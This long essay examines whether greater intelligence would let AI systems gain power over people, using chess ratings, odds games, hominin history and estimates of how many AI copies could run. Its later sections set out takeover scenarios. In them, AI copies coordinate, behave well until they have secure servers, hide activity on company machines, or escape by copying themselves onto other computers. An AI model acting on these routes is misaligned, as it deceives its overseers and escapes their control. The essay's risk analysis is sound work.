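Voting works badly on the moves that decide such a game. Suppose 101 people vote independently between two moves. If each has a 60 percent chance of choosing the better one, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if the position is deceptive and each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time, and adding voters will make it right even less often.

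Groups do much better when a good answer is easy to recognise. If one person in 1,000 can solve a problem and everyone can check the solution, a random group of 5,000 will solve it more than 99 percent of the time. Groups can also divide up work. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bombs, and no one, however clever, could have enriched the uranium alone. Grace points out that the project still took a long time after von Neumann joined.

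Individual ability matters most where a task needs one coherent train of thought. Grace gives the example of mathematics, where humanity can solve only problems that its best mathematicians can solve. A machine slightly better than the best mathematician would therefore be ahead of humanity as a whole on that measure. It would still be far behind humanity in work such as building a power station or governing a country.

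### What the comparisons should measure

People in the same society draw on roughly the same stock of knowledge, which is the main source of human power, so comparing them leaves that source out. Someone twice as clever as her neighbours can, as Grace puts it, buy a larger share of what society already makes, but her phones and medicines aren't twice as good. Her modest lead is good evidence of what extra intelligence brings to one more member of a society, such as an AI system that works for a wage or for an owner, but poor evidence of what would happen if AI systems formed their own society.

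The argument from hominins has the same fault. Ancient DNA suggests that early modern humans had about five times as many breeding adults as Neanderthals over the long run. In Henrich's model, the larger population gains an extra $1.6\beta$ of skill each generation, even if its members are no cleverer. That could have given modern humans a growing lead in tools over equally able Neanderthals. The calculation assumes that everyone in each population could learn from everyone else, which was certainly false. The first modern humans in central Europe were also about as few and isolated as the Neanderthals. But the calculation shows why comparing the ability of one Neanderthal with that of one modern human may be irrelevant to explaining such a lead.

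Grace proposes looking at the total amount of thinking that AI systems do and how much of it serves their own aims. She thinks AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if all of them together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. An IQ score for a single system, even if it meant something, would not distinguish these two cases.

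The cultural explanation is therefore less reassuring than it first seems. Alice was weak because she had no one to learn from, while an AI system can start with much of what humanity has written down. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating with each other. But a person's power also depends on being employed, listened to, paid and allowed to vote, and she thinks AI systems' main handicap is that people may choose not to give them those things.

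## How wide the human range is and what a larger advantage would buy

Chess ratings suggest that human ability spans a large part of the possible range. A beginner is much further below the world's best player than that player is below the best play anyone thinks possible. In a popular picture of intelligence, by contrast, the least able adult and Einstein are almost side by side. Vinding quotes a version that gives rats 30 points, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100, with future machines perhaps many hundreds of points higher. If that picture is right, human careers cover only a small part of the scale, and we can learn little from them about a machine far above it.

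Yudkowsky drew the picture in the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, and Bostrom used a similar one in his 2015 talk. It combines a claim about the range of intelligence below humans with a claim about the range above them. The range below affects how suddenly AI would pass from weak to brilliant, but the range above matters more for power because it limits how far ahead of people any machine could get.

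### Evidence from human performance

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide compared with the range of ability below it. On most tasks, some people can do nothing and a few are world champions. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although they have much the same kind of body.

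However, a modest lead in ability can produce a much larger lead in output when its gains multiply. If finishing a research paper takes eight steps and one researcher is a third better than another at each step, she will finish about ten times as many papers, because $(4/3)^8 \approx 10$. AI Impacts also accepts that learning and skills other than thinking may explain part of these gaps in output. So a tenfold difference in output is weak evidence of a wide range in ability.

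### Elo ratings

Chess has a better measure, because players meet and somebody wins. If the stronger player's Elo rating is $D$ points higher, that player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives $1/(1+0.1)$, or 91 percent. A lead of 700 points gives about 98.25 percent and leaves the weaker side 1.75 percent. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. The table that FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses for its own ratings has 92 percent for 400 points and 99 percent for 700, figures that match a bell curve instead of this formula.

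An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A player who scores 91 percent over 100 games may have won 91 and lost 9, or won 82 and drawn 18.

Vinding uses these ratings to test the picture of the idiot and Einstein. A complete beginner has a rating of about 300, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The best possible player would have an estimated rating of around 3,600. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is about 2,500 points, while the gap between Carlsen and the best possible player is only about 700, roughly the same as between a strong amateur and Carlsen. Under the rating formula, a beginner 2,500 points behind would score about one point in 1.8 million games. Nobody plays such matches, so that figure comes from adding up many smaller gaps between players who do meet.

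### Why engine ratings are not human ratings

Some lists of chess programs now include ratings well above 3,600. Pohl (2026), who tests chess programs, puts the latest release of the leading program, Stockfish 19, at 3,905. These ratings don't mean that machines have broken through Vinding's ceiling, because a rating only compares players within the same pool, as the chess website Lichess explains, and these programs play each other, not people. Whoever makes a list also chooses the number it starts from. Pohl started his by fixing Stockfish 19 at 3,905, and he calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no human or realistic Elo exists for programs this strong.

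An engine's rating depends heavily on the list chosen. Stockfish 18, the previous release, is rated 3,875 on Pohl's list and 3,665 at the longest thinking time in the Computer Chess Index (2026). On two lists for chess variants in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), it is rated 3,829 and 4,093.

Rating gaps between programs are also larger on these lists than they would be against people. The program Komodo was about 300 points above older versions of Rybka on engine lists, but did only about 200 points better against grandmasters. In the discussion *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman explained that testers start engine games from random openings, while a weaker human can steer toward an opening that tends to end in a draw. In the same discussion, Laskos converts an engine rating to a human one by taking 70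 percent of it and adding 840, which turns 3,829 and 4,093 into roughly 3,520 and 3,705. He made the rule for a different list and had no human results that high to check it against, but both numbers are near Vinding's estimate of the ceiling.

Other signs suggest that the top programs have little room to improve. Pohl starts his test games from openings chosen to avoid draws, yet 63 percent of 27,000 games were drawn. White won 9,835 games and Black won 40, so the side favored by the opening won nearly every game that had a winner. Stockfish 16, which is three years older than Stockfish 19, still scored 37 percent against it. In the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 18 is rated 227 points above Stockfish 12 when the programs have little thinking time, but only 135 points above it at the longest thinking time.

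### How long machines took to cross the range

Another measure of the human range is how long developers took to get machines across it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives about 49 years, from a program at beginner level in 1957 to one rated higher than any person. Vinding counts a little over 40, because he stops in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov. AI Impacts made similar estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Shorter summaries by AI Impacts (2020) cover StarCraft, a war game, and ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

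| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than any human | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5 percent to 97.6 percent | 14 months |

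FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Most people would score zero on these problems, so an AI that scored 5 percent was already ahead of nearly everyone, and the 14 months between the two scores cover only the top of the human range. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. General-purpose AI systems therefore took about six years to get from a schoolchild's level in mathematics to the top of the human range.

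AI took decades to cross the human range in board games, which is consistent with a wide range, while its faster progress in mathematics is consistent with a narrower one. But the time taken also depends on how much effort went into the research. Computer Go was a small field in the 1980s, while the largest companies in the world now fund AI research. The result also depends on whether one counts training time or research time. AlphaGo Zero needed only a few days of training, but researchers had spent more than 30 years learning how to write such a program.

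So we can't determine how wide the human range is from crossing times. They are evidence against the idea that a machine *must* pass from village idiot to genius almost at once, since in several games the crossing took as long as a human career. Progress on FrontierMath is a reason not to assume that the next crossing will be as slow.

### Why there is no common unit

General ability has no equivalent of an Elo rating because no contest pits everyone against everyone at everything. An average over many tasks would require choosing the tasks and how much weight to give each. In arithmetic, as Barak and Edelman note, a ten-dollar calculator beats every person on Earth, and the differences between people are negligible by comparison, as they are on Yudkowsky's scale. In draughts, perfect play leads to a draw, so no machine can get far ahead of a person who rarely makes mistakes. Whether people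 look nearly equal in general ability therefore depends on how much weight the average gives to tasks like arithmetic and draughts.

This difficulty arises even within one task. Suppose Ann solves 50 percent of the problems in a test, Ben 90 percent and Cleo 99 percent. Ben solves 40 percentage points more than Ann, and Cleo solves only 9 more than Ben, so the gap between Ann and Ben is larger if we count problems solved. But Ben makes a fifth as many mistakes as Ann, and Cleo makes a tenth as many as Ben, so the gap between Ben and Cleo is larger if we compare mistakes. The ranking is the same either way, and the test gives us no reason to prefer one measure over the other.

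AI Impacts would prefer to measure distance by how hard it is to build a machine at each level, but has no formal unit for that either. Vinding's chess argument is a sound objection to the claim that the human range is narrow on every task, but it can't show that the range is wide in general, and he grants that chess is one limited game. The claim that people are nearly equal is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies a purpose. When the purpose is to compare power, the useful question is how much its owner would gain from an advantage of a given size.

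### Chess with missing pieces

One way to measure an advantage in skill is by how much the stronger side can give up and still win. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that unless you were a chess master, you would probably lose to Carlsen even if he started without a rook. The larger the difference in skill, the more pieces he would have to remove to make the game even.

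The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested how large a material advantage an ordinary player needs to beat Stockfish 14. With a rating equivalent to about 1,100, titotal could expect to win about once in 1.3 million games from a normal start. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal's first win came about 30 games later.

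At queen odds, titotal won by avoiding large mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal started with 39 points against 30. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, the count was 27 against 18, so the lead had grown from 30 percent to 50 percent and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook was much less useful, because a rook starts in the corner and usually joins the game late, and by then Stockfish had won back most of the difference.

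titotal concluded that at some level of imbalance the task is too hard for any intelligence. That seems right, but Stockfish was a poor program for finding the level. It picks moves that are best against an opponent who plays nearly perfectly. When every move loses against such an opponent, it has little reason to prefer the one that a person would find confusing.

Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to give odds to people. Kaufman, who runs these versions on his home computers, described a chess club tournament in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and an online challenge in its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). He recounts the matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In the table, blitz means a few minutes for the whole game and bullet about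 one minute.

| Opponents | What Leela gave up | Pace | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | A rook | Slow | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | A rook | Blitz | Won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Nakamura | A knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Nakamura | A rook | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura | A queen | Bullet | Drew the match |
| Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | A queen for a knight | Blitz | Lost 20–14 |

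In Jerusalem, the human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. No one beat it at rook odds with a Lichess accuracy score below 97 percent. From these games, Kaufman estimates that a slow game against Leela is even at rook odds for a player rated about 2,400, the level of an international master, and at knight odds for a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600.

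These results support Yudkowsky and Soares on the exchange rate. They also show how much titotal's result depended on the choice of program. Kaufman writes that a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even at queen odds in blitz. titotal, who is more than 1,000 rating points weaker, had found the same handicap easy. The pace of blitz explains part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from using a program that plays for human mistakes.

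This also weakens the argument from the ceiling. A perfect player might be only 700 points above Carlsen in normal games, yet two programs with nearly equal ratings can differ greatly in how large a handicap they can give a person. Kaufman expects the odds programs to keep improving much faster than ordinary chess programs. AI Impacts makes a similar point about draughts, where programs reached perfect play in 2007 but could still get better at beating imperfect opponents.

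More thinking time helps the side with more pieces. Kaufman estimates that the difference between fast and slow games is about 600 points at rook odds, compared with around 500 in normal chess. In the challenge that Xiong won, Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, and Kaufman then allowed people an extra second a move. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that their program would be level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time, which is about seven seconds for the whole game if the champion has two hours.

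Extra material also helps skilled players more than weak ones. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece by accident anyway. A 50-point gain raises a player's expected score from 50 to 57 percent. If the comparison carries over, humanity's armies and money would help it only to the extent that it can use them well.

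### What limits the gains from ability

Greater intelligence stops helping once there is no better move to find. Any adult can learn to draw every game of noughts and crosses, so a superintelligent opponent would do no better against them than a bright child. Chess has more room for improvement, and most practical problems probably have more still, since an inventor can add new options. Nobody has measured how much room for improvement there is in persuading a parliament or running an army.

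Luck also limits what a larger advantage can achieve. In 2026 a young Thai player rated 1,858 beat the top grandmaster Andrey Esipenko (ChessBase, *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM*, 2026). If Esipenko's rating was about 2,700, the boy's expected score under the formula was 0.8 percent, although young players are often stronger than their ratings. Such upsets will happen now and then when people play thousands of games. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* notes that even a 600-point lead does not guarantee a win.

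Most contests involve far more luck than chess. Suppose a coin toss settles half of all games and skill settles the rest. A player who wins every game of skill will then score 75 percent, so even a player as far above an opponent as Carlsen is above a beginner could lead by only 191 points on the Elo scale. If people's results in business or politics, for example, fall within a narrow range, the reason may be that ability has little influence on the results, rather than that people have similar ability. In that case, a machine would run into the same limit.

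Chaos limits planning in particular. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every $T$ days, a forecast stays useful for

$$t = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{largest tolerable error}}{\text{initial error}}\right)$$

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days and we can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one, the forecast is good for about 20 days. Making the initial measurements 1,000 times as accurate adds only about 20 more days. Reaching 60 days requires measurements a million times as accurate as the original ones.

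### Barak and Edelman on long horizons

Barak and Edelman rely on this kind of limit when they predict that AI systems will be more useful as engineers than as chief executives. They think the error in any forecast about a complex system grows with the time horizon until a simple rule of thumb does as well as the forecast. They cite forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to skip questions that are too easy or too unpredictable and work on those in between, where effort improves accuracy.

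They compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser suggests a decision and explains how it would improve something people can check, such as market share. The executive follows a strategy that nobody can summarise, much as a program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that fill an enormous tree of possible replies. The company would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years before it paid off. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would agree to this, and see little evidence that such strategies work in a world so much less predictable than chess. (They also expect human leaders to have AI help of their own.)

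They see training as a further obstacle. If a learner gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, it will reach the reward in about 60 percent of ten-step tasks but only about 0.6 percent of hundred-step ones, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from on the longer tasks. This was a stronger point when they wrote, when reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games. AI systems have since learned to carry out much longer tasks.

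Their case is strongest for forecasts. A country's position in ten years depends on elections, inventions and accidents that no amount of thinking can predict today. Strategy is different because almost everyone revises a ten-year plan as events unfold, and repeated good short-term decisions can add up to a long-term advantage. A campaign manager who can't predict next year's polls can still respond to this week's a little better than her opponent does. A company that grows 1 percent a week faster than a rival of the same size will be 68 percent larger after a year, even if it never forecasts more than a week ahead.

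One reader of the essay pointed out that an AI system needs only a single long-range scheme that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. Another objected that scientists often plan further ahead than executives. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many companies plan mainly for the next quarter. If that is right, the modest test scores of Swedish mayors and chief executives are even weaker evidence about long-term planning than Barak and Edelman suppose.

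### Only relative skill counts

The usual reply to all these limits is that someone can win a contest by being better than the opponent, without being perfect or able to predict chaotic systems. The Elo formula, for example, calculates a player's expected score using only the difference between the two players' ratings. Yudkowsky and Soares describe stock traders racing to act on the same news. The fastest may be only milliseconds ahead and still take most of the profit.

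They accept that even very advanced aliens could not count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly, but a person could not say whether the aliens' estimate was too high or too low. They call one party "efficient" relative to another when the weaker party can't predict the stronger one's mistakes. Carlsen is efficient relative to most players, though not relative to Stockfish. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to find an obvious blunder in a superior opponent's plan, but the weaker side can sometimes win without finding one. With an extra queen, titotal beat Stockfish even though he could not have improved on its moves.

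The reply also holds only in contests where skill affects the result. If a war depends on next month's weather, which neither side can forecast, the side with more ships has the better chance however clever the other is. If one side can forecast three weeks ahead and the other only two, the difference may be decisive. Low headroom limits how far ahead anyone can get, but people could still be well below the ceiling. Luck and chaos make a lead less useful in any one contest, and something like a war for control of a country is unlikely to allow a second attempt.

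A lead in knowledge can also shrink as others learn what the leader knows. Barak and Edelman observe that people needed thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. An idea that is hard to discover is often easy to copy once somebody has used it. But secrecy slows copying, and a side that makes discoveries faster than its rivals can copy them will stay ahead.

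### How real struggles for power differ from chess

Some features of chess do carry over to struggles for power. Opponents look for each other's weak points, so even a rare mistake can do great damage. The side with more resources should also keep things simple. titotal won by exchanging pieces, and the people who beat Leela in Jerusalem won by simplifying into endgames. Leela won by keeping the board so complicated that someone eventually overlooked something. For people facing a hostile AI system, cutting the power to a data centre would be simpler than a contest of hacking and counter-hacking.

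As titotal acknowledges, real conflict differs from chess in several ways that favour the more able side. Chess players see the whole board, whereas real opponents hide their forces and intentions. Real opponents can also invent new weapons and persuade people on the other side to defect, and Cortés won Mexico largely with other people's soldiers. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and mention trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But swindlers talk adults out of their savings every day, and dogs and small children are odd examples because they can't follow an argument as adults can.

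A chess game also has an agreed start, and a player can't use an extra queen without knowing that the game has begun. Several of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AI system would not announce itself while it was weak, and that catching it in a lie is itself a contest of wits.

Other differences between chess and real conflict favour the side with more resources. A queen is less than a quarter of a chess army, while an AI system that people discovered early might face all the world's militaries with no resources of its own, running on computers that need electricity that people supply. titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to your servers. Engineers, voters and suppliers, unlike chess pieces, can also refuse to take part, so a strategy that needs thousands of them to cooperate may fail because a few say no. People can also change the rules before the game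 starts, for instance by deciding which machines an AI system may control.

We therefore can't use chess to estimate how large a material advantage would offset a given gap in intelligence in a real conflict, and titotal doesn't claim that we can. Generals have beaten armies far more than 30 percent larger than their own, so humans would need a much larger advantage than that to match the value of an extra queen in chess. The size of humans' advantage would also depend on when the conflict began. An AI confined to one company's servers would start with almost no resources, while one that already ran factories, banks and weapons would start with control of many of ours.

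## How AI systems differ from both smarter people and another species

An AI system resembles a clever colleague in some ways and a rival population in others, but several of the features that matter for power are found in neither. The table compares the three, and its last column gives the closer match to AI.

| Feature | A smarter person | A rival hominin | AI systems | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
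| Shape of ability | Better than others at most mental tasks | Probably much like ours | Far above people at some tasks, below them at others | Neither |
| Numbers | One | Grow over generations | As many copies as the chips can run | Neither |
| Speed of thought | Slightly faster | About the same as ours | Perhaps 10 to 100 times ours | Neither |
| Passing on skills | Years of teaching | Years of teaching | Every new copy has them at once | Neither |
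| Acting as a separate group | Rarely | Yes | Possible, if copies coordinate | Hominin, if they do |
| Inherited knowledge | The same as everyone else's | Its own traditions | Much of what people have written | Smarter person |
| Legal standing | Property, wages and a vote | No shared law | None, and people own the systems | Neither |
| Dependence on the other side | High | Low | High, for chips, power and repairs | Smarter person |
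| The other side's access to the same ability | Can hire the person | Can copy some techniques | Can use similar systems as tools | Smarter person |

### An uneven set of abilities

People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. Neanderthals hunted and made tools much as early modern humans did, so their strengths and weaknesses were probably close to ours.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale can rank AI systems against people. They define intelligence broadly as the ability to achieve goals, so any single score would depend on how much weight each task received. They call AI "strange" because it combines superhuman results with mistakes few people would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. In their view, a mistake like that no more proves a system stupid than optical illusions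 prove that people are. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with high scores in people.

Among people, the correlation of about 0.3 between test scores and success includes the effects of other traits that high scorers tend to have. Swedish conscripts with high test scores, for example, also tended to get higher marks for leadership. An AI system could score high without having those other traits, so we can't assume that its success would rise with its score as much as a person's does.

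Results on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, seem to suggest the opposite. When scores on many tests rise and fall together, one number, which psychologists call a general factor, can summarise most of the differences between test-takers. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). In AI models, the share is often higher. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports 79 percent across 12 benchmarks and 96 model versions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models, and Krakauer found 90 percent in a small set of 19.

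Part of the pattern comes from mixing old and new models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so most of it remained. Krakauer also reports that the share dropped to 64 percent among models released after September 2024, as developers began training some of them to reason at length, but that group had only four models.

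Zhu also tested how much one number leaves out. An average of a model's other scores accounted for 77 percent of the variation on benchmarks that imitate paid work. A three-number summary accounted for 81 percent, but it did worse than the average under some other prediction methods. A single scale therefore works rather well for comparing one AI model with another.

It is less clear why AI systems' abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. There may be one deep ability, so that improving it improves everything. Or there may be many unrelated abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at operating computers for their overall level but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI counts as slight evidence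 for the second possibility. If that is right, AI systems could get better at programming without getting better at winning allies. Patel similarly says that training AI on valuable tasks such as coding has no strong connection with power.

But all these figures compare models only with other models. Suppose two people score 80 and 90 on puzzles but 20 and 30 on science questions, while two AI models score 20 and 30 on the puzzles and 80 and 90 on the science. Within each pair, a single number is enough to rank the two. But whether the better model is ahead of the better person depends on how much someone decides puzzles and science should each count.

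*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) analyzes people and models together, and needed four scales to fit both. Most people get nearly all of certain abstract puzzles right but do little better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. At the end of August 2026, the best models ranked above every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. They were about level with skilled non-specialists on long practical tasks, and probably above average people but below experts on the puzzles. Only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently.

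Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right about comparisons between AI and people, even though a single scale works fairly well for comparing AI models with each other. But their argument is less reassuring than it might seem. An AI's weakness helps people only while the AI is worse than they are in that area, and on the Policy Lab's trend, models would pass individual experts on the puzzles in 2027. A system can also work around a weakness. For example, if it was bad at reading people's moods, it could pay someone who was good at it.

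### Copies, speed and shared skills

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Developers use enormous computing power to find those numbers, but any suitable machine can then load the file and run the model with far less. A million machines can run it at once, and each copy starts with all the original's skills. If a job takes 1,000 hours to learn, training a million people takes a billion hours, while a model has to learn the job only once.

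Copies of an AI system don't automatically share what they learn after training. If one copy works out how a customer keeps its accounts, the others will know only if it leaves them notes or developers add the lesson to the next round of training.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times human speed, a copy would do a year's thinking in about a week. But it could not make concrete set faster or a court hear a case sooner, and Amodei accepts that the physical world may limit such systems.

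The supply of AI chips has recently doubled in about a year (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*). Hominin populations grew far more slowly. Even at 20 percent a generation, the rate for hunter-gatherers with room to expand, a population takes nearly four generations to double.

Copying an AI model has drawbacks. In an office of 50 people, someone will almost certainly see through a forged email that fools nine people in ten, but an email that fools an AI model may fool every copy. In Derex and Boyd's experiment with virtual tools, groups invented most when they were only partly connected, so a million copies that shared everything might explore fewer ideas than a million people.

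### Whether numbers could be enough

Most arguments for an AI takeover assume a machine far more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, dropped that assumption in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined a system that could do about what a person working remotely can do, and asked how many copies its developer could run on the computers that had trained it. He assumed that training would take $10^{30}$ calculations and that running one copy would take $10^{14}$ a second:

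$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\text{ per second}} = 10^{16}\text{ seconds} \approx 300\text{ million years}$$

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on fewer of them. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks such a population could defeat humanity if it worked together, even with no member cleverer than a human.

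The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an H100, a widely used AI chip, takes about half an hour to do an hour of expert work, counting only tasks that models could already do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as about $2 \times 10^{15}$ calculations a second, so a copy working at an expert's pace would need half a chip, or about $10^{15}$ calculations a second. That is ten times Karnofsky's figure and would cut his 300 million copies to 30 million. Models that reason at length before answering may need even more computing power.

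For an example closer to the present, take a company with a million H100s that uses half of them to run AI workers. Assume that each chip runs two workers at human speed, as Milkweed's estimate implies, and that they work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. The company then has the equivalent of

$$500{,}000 \times 2 \times \frac{168}{40} = 4.2 \text{ million full-time workers}$$

With Karnofsky's lower estimate of the computing power each worker needs, the company would have 42 million. If the number of chips doubled every year and nothing else changed, the total would reach a billion, roughly Milkweed's figure for all the world's knowledge workers, in about eight years using the higher estimate and under five using the lower. The company could also run fewer workers at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run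 about a million copies at 50 times human speed, using 6 percent of its computing power.

Published estimates of how much human work AI could do vary widely, as do their assumptions. Milkweed calculated that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2024 could do 8 million hours of human work per hour. Less than a year later, Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. A digital worker may be able to do only part of a person's job, so counting digital workers can greatly overstate how many people AI could replace.

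Karnofsky's argument also depends on the copies acting together against people, which he assumes for the sake of argument. A large group has little power without a shared plan. Cortés's Mexican allies far outnumbered his Spaniards, but the Spaniards still ended up ruling them. Copies of one model might form a shared plan more easily than those allies, who came from rival cities, because the copies would have the same training and probably much the same aims. But if 300 million copies each do what their users ask, the power they bring goes to whoever directs them.

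Karnofsky argues that switching off the computers might not stop AI copies with a common plan, because they would mostly behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. They might persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines by appearing to do normal work. He admits that these scenarios are speculative. They are most plausible where AI systems already do most of a company's computer security, because few people would be able to notice.

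Limiting the number of copies offers limited protection, because a single system that escaped control could copy itself onto any suitable computers it managed to break into or rent. Karnofsky therefore thinks a world with plenty of spare chips and few AI systems might be even more dangerous.

### Firms without people

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes how copies of an AI might gain influence without rebelling. He imagines a company staffed entirely by AI that can do any job. It could copy its best engineer thousands of times, or copy a whole team that works well together. Copies of the AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, check every piece of code, answer every customer and report back to a central model that learns from all the copies.

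Successful companies today cannot reproduce themselves, because their habits and know-how depend on particular people. An automated company could copy itself, so its methods would spread much as useful genes do. Patel doubts that one company would necessarily take over the whole economy, because without competitors a very large firm may lose touch with what customers want. He thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that this picture is roughly right.

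Competition with AI systems resembles the models of Neanderthal replacement more than an office rivalry. A small advantage is enough to displace the other side if it lasts, even without any attack. But when businesses lose this kind of competition, they go bankrupt, while their owners and workers survive and can still vote.

An automated company would still have human shareholders, who would receive its profits. But Patel notes that its AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders knew "roughly nothing". Shareholders who can't tell whether a decision served them have little real control over the managers, whatever their legal rights. Patel also expects copies of an AI to work for the firm more reliably than human employees do, since all of them would share the firm's aims. But if the original AI has a different aim, all the managers copied from it will too.

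### Knowledge without rights

AI systems start with far more knowledge than any newcomer to a human society. Barak and Edelman assume that a typical worker reads or hears about ten pages a day and that a future AI model will train on about a trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The worker would need about 500,000 years to take in that much (they say 5 million, apparently by mistake). Starting with this knowledge removes most of the handicap of Grace's Stone Age genius. Grace points out that AI systems may still lack some knowledge, because people also learn by copying habits and by using things like factories, whose design contains know-how nobody wrote down.

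In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) draw a more radical conclusion from this inheritance. They argue that large models, like writing, markets or libraries, are a way for people to use what other people have recorded, and are not agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote. If so, comparing AI with clever people or with Neanderthals is a mistake, since there is no second party to gain power. Their account of where the knowledge comes from still holds up. The comparison with a library fits less well now that AI agents carry out hours of work on their own. Farrell and colleagues accept that future systems could be agents in the full sense.

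Unlike smarter people, AI systems lack legal rights. A clever immigrant can take a job, save her wages, buy a house and eventually vote. Grace expects AI systems to do most of their work for sale, as people do, but the pay will probably go to the people who own them. An AI system that writes a brilliant advertisement then gains nothing, unless it slips in something that serves its own aims. AI systems also differ from hominins, who fed themselves and had no shared law to exclude them. AI systems need people to make chips, supply electricity and repair the machines, and people could in principle refuse to do so.

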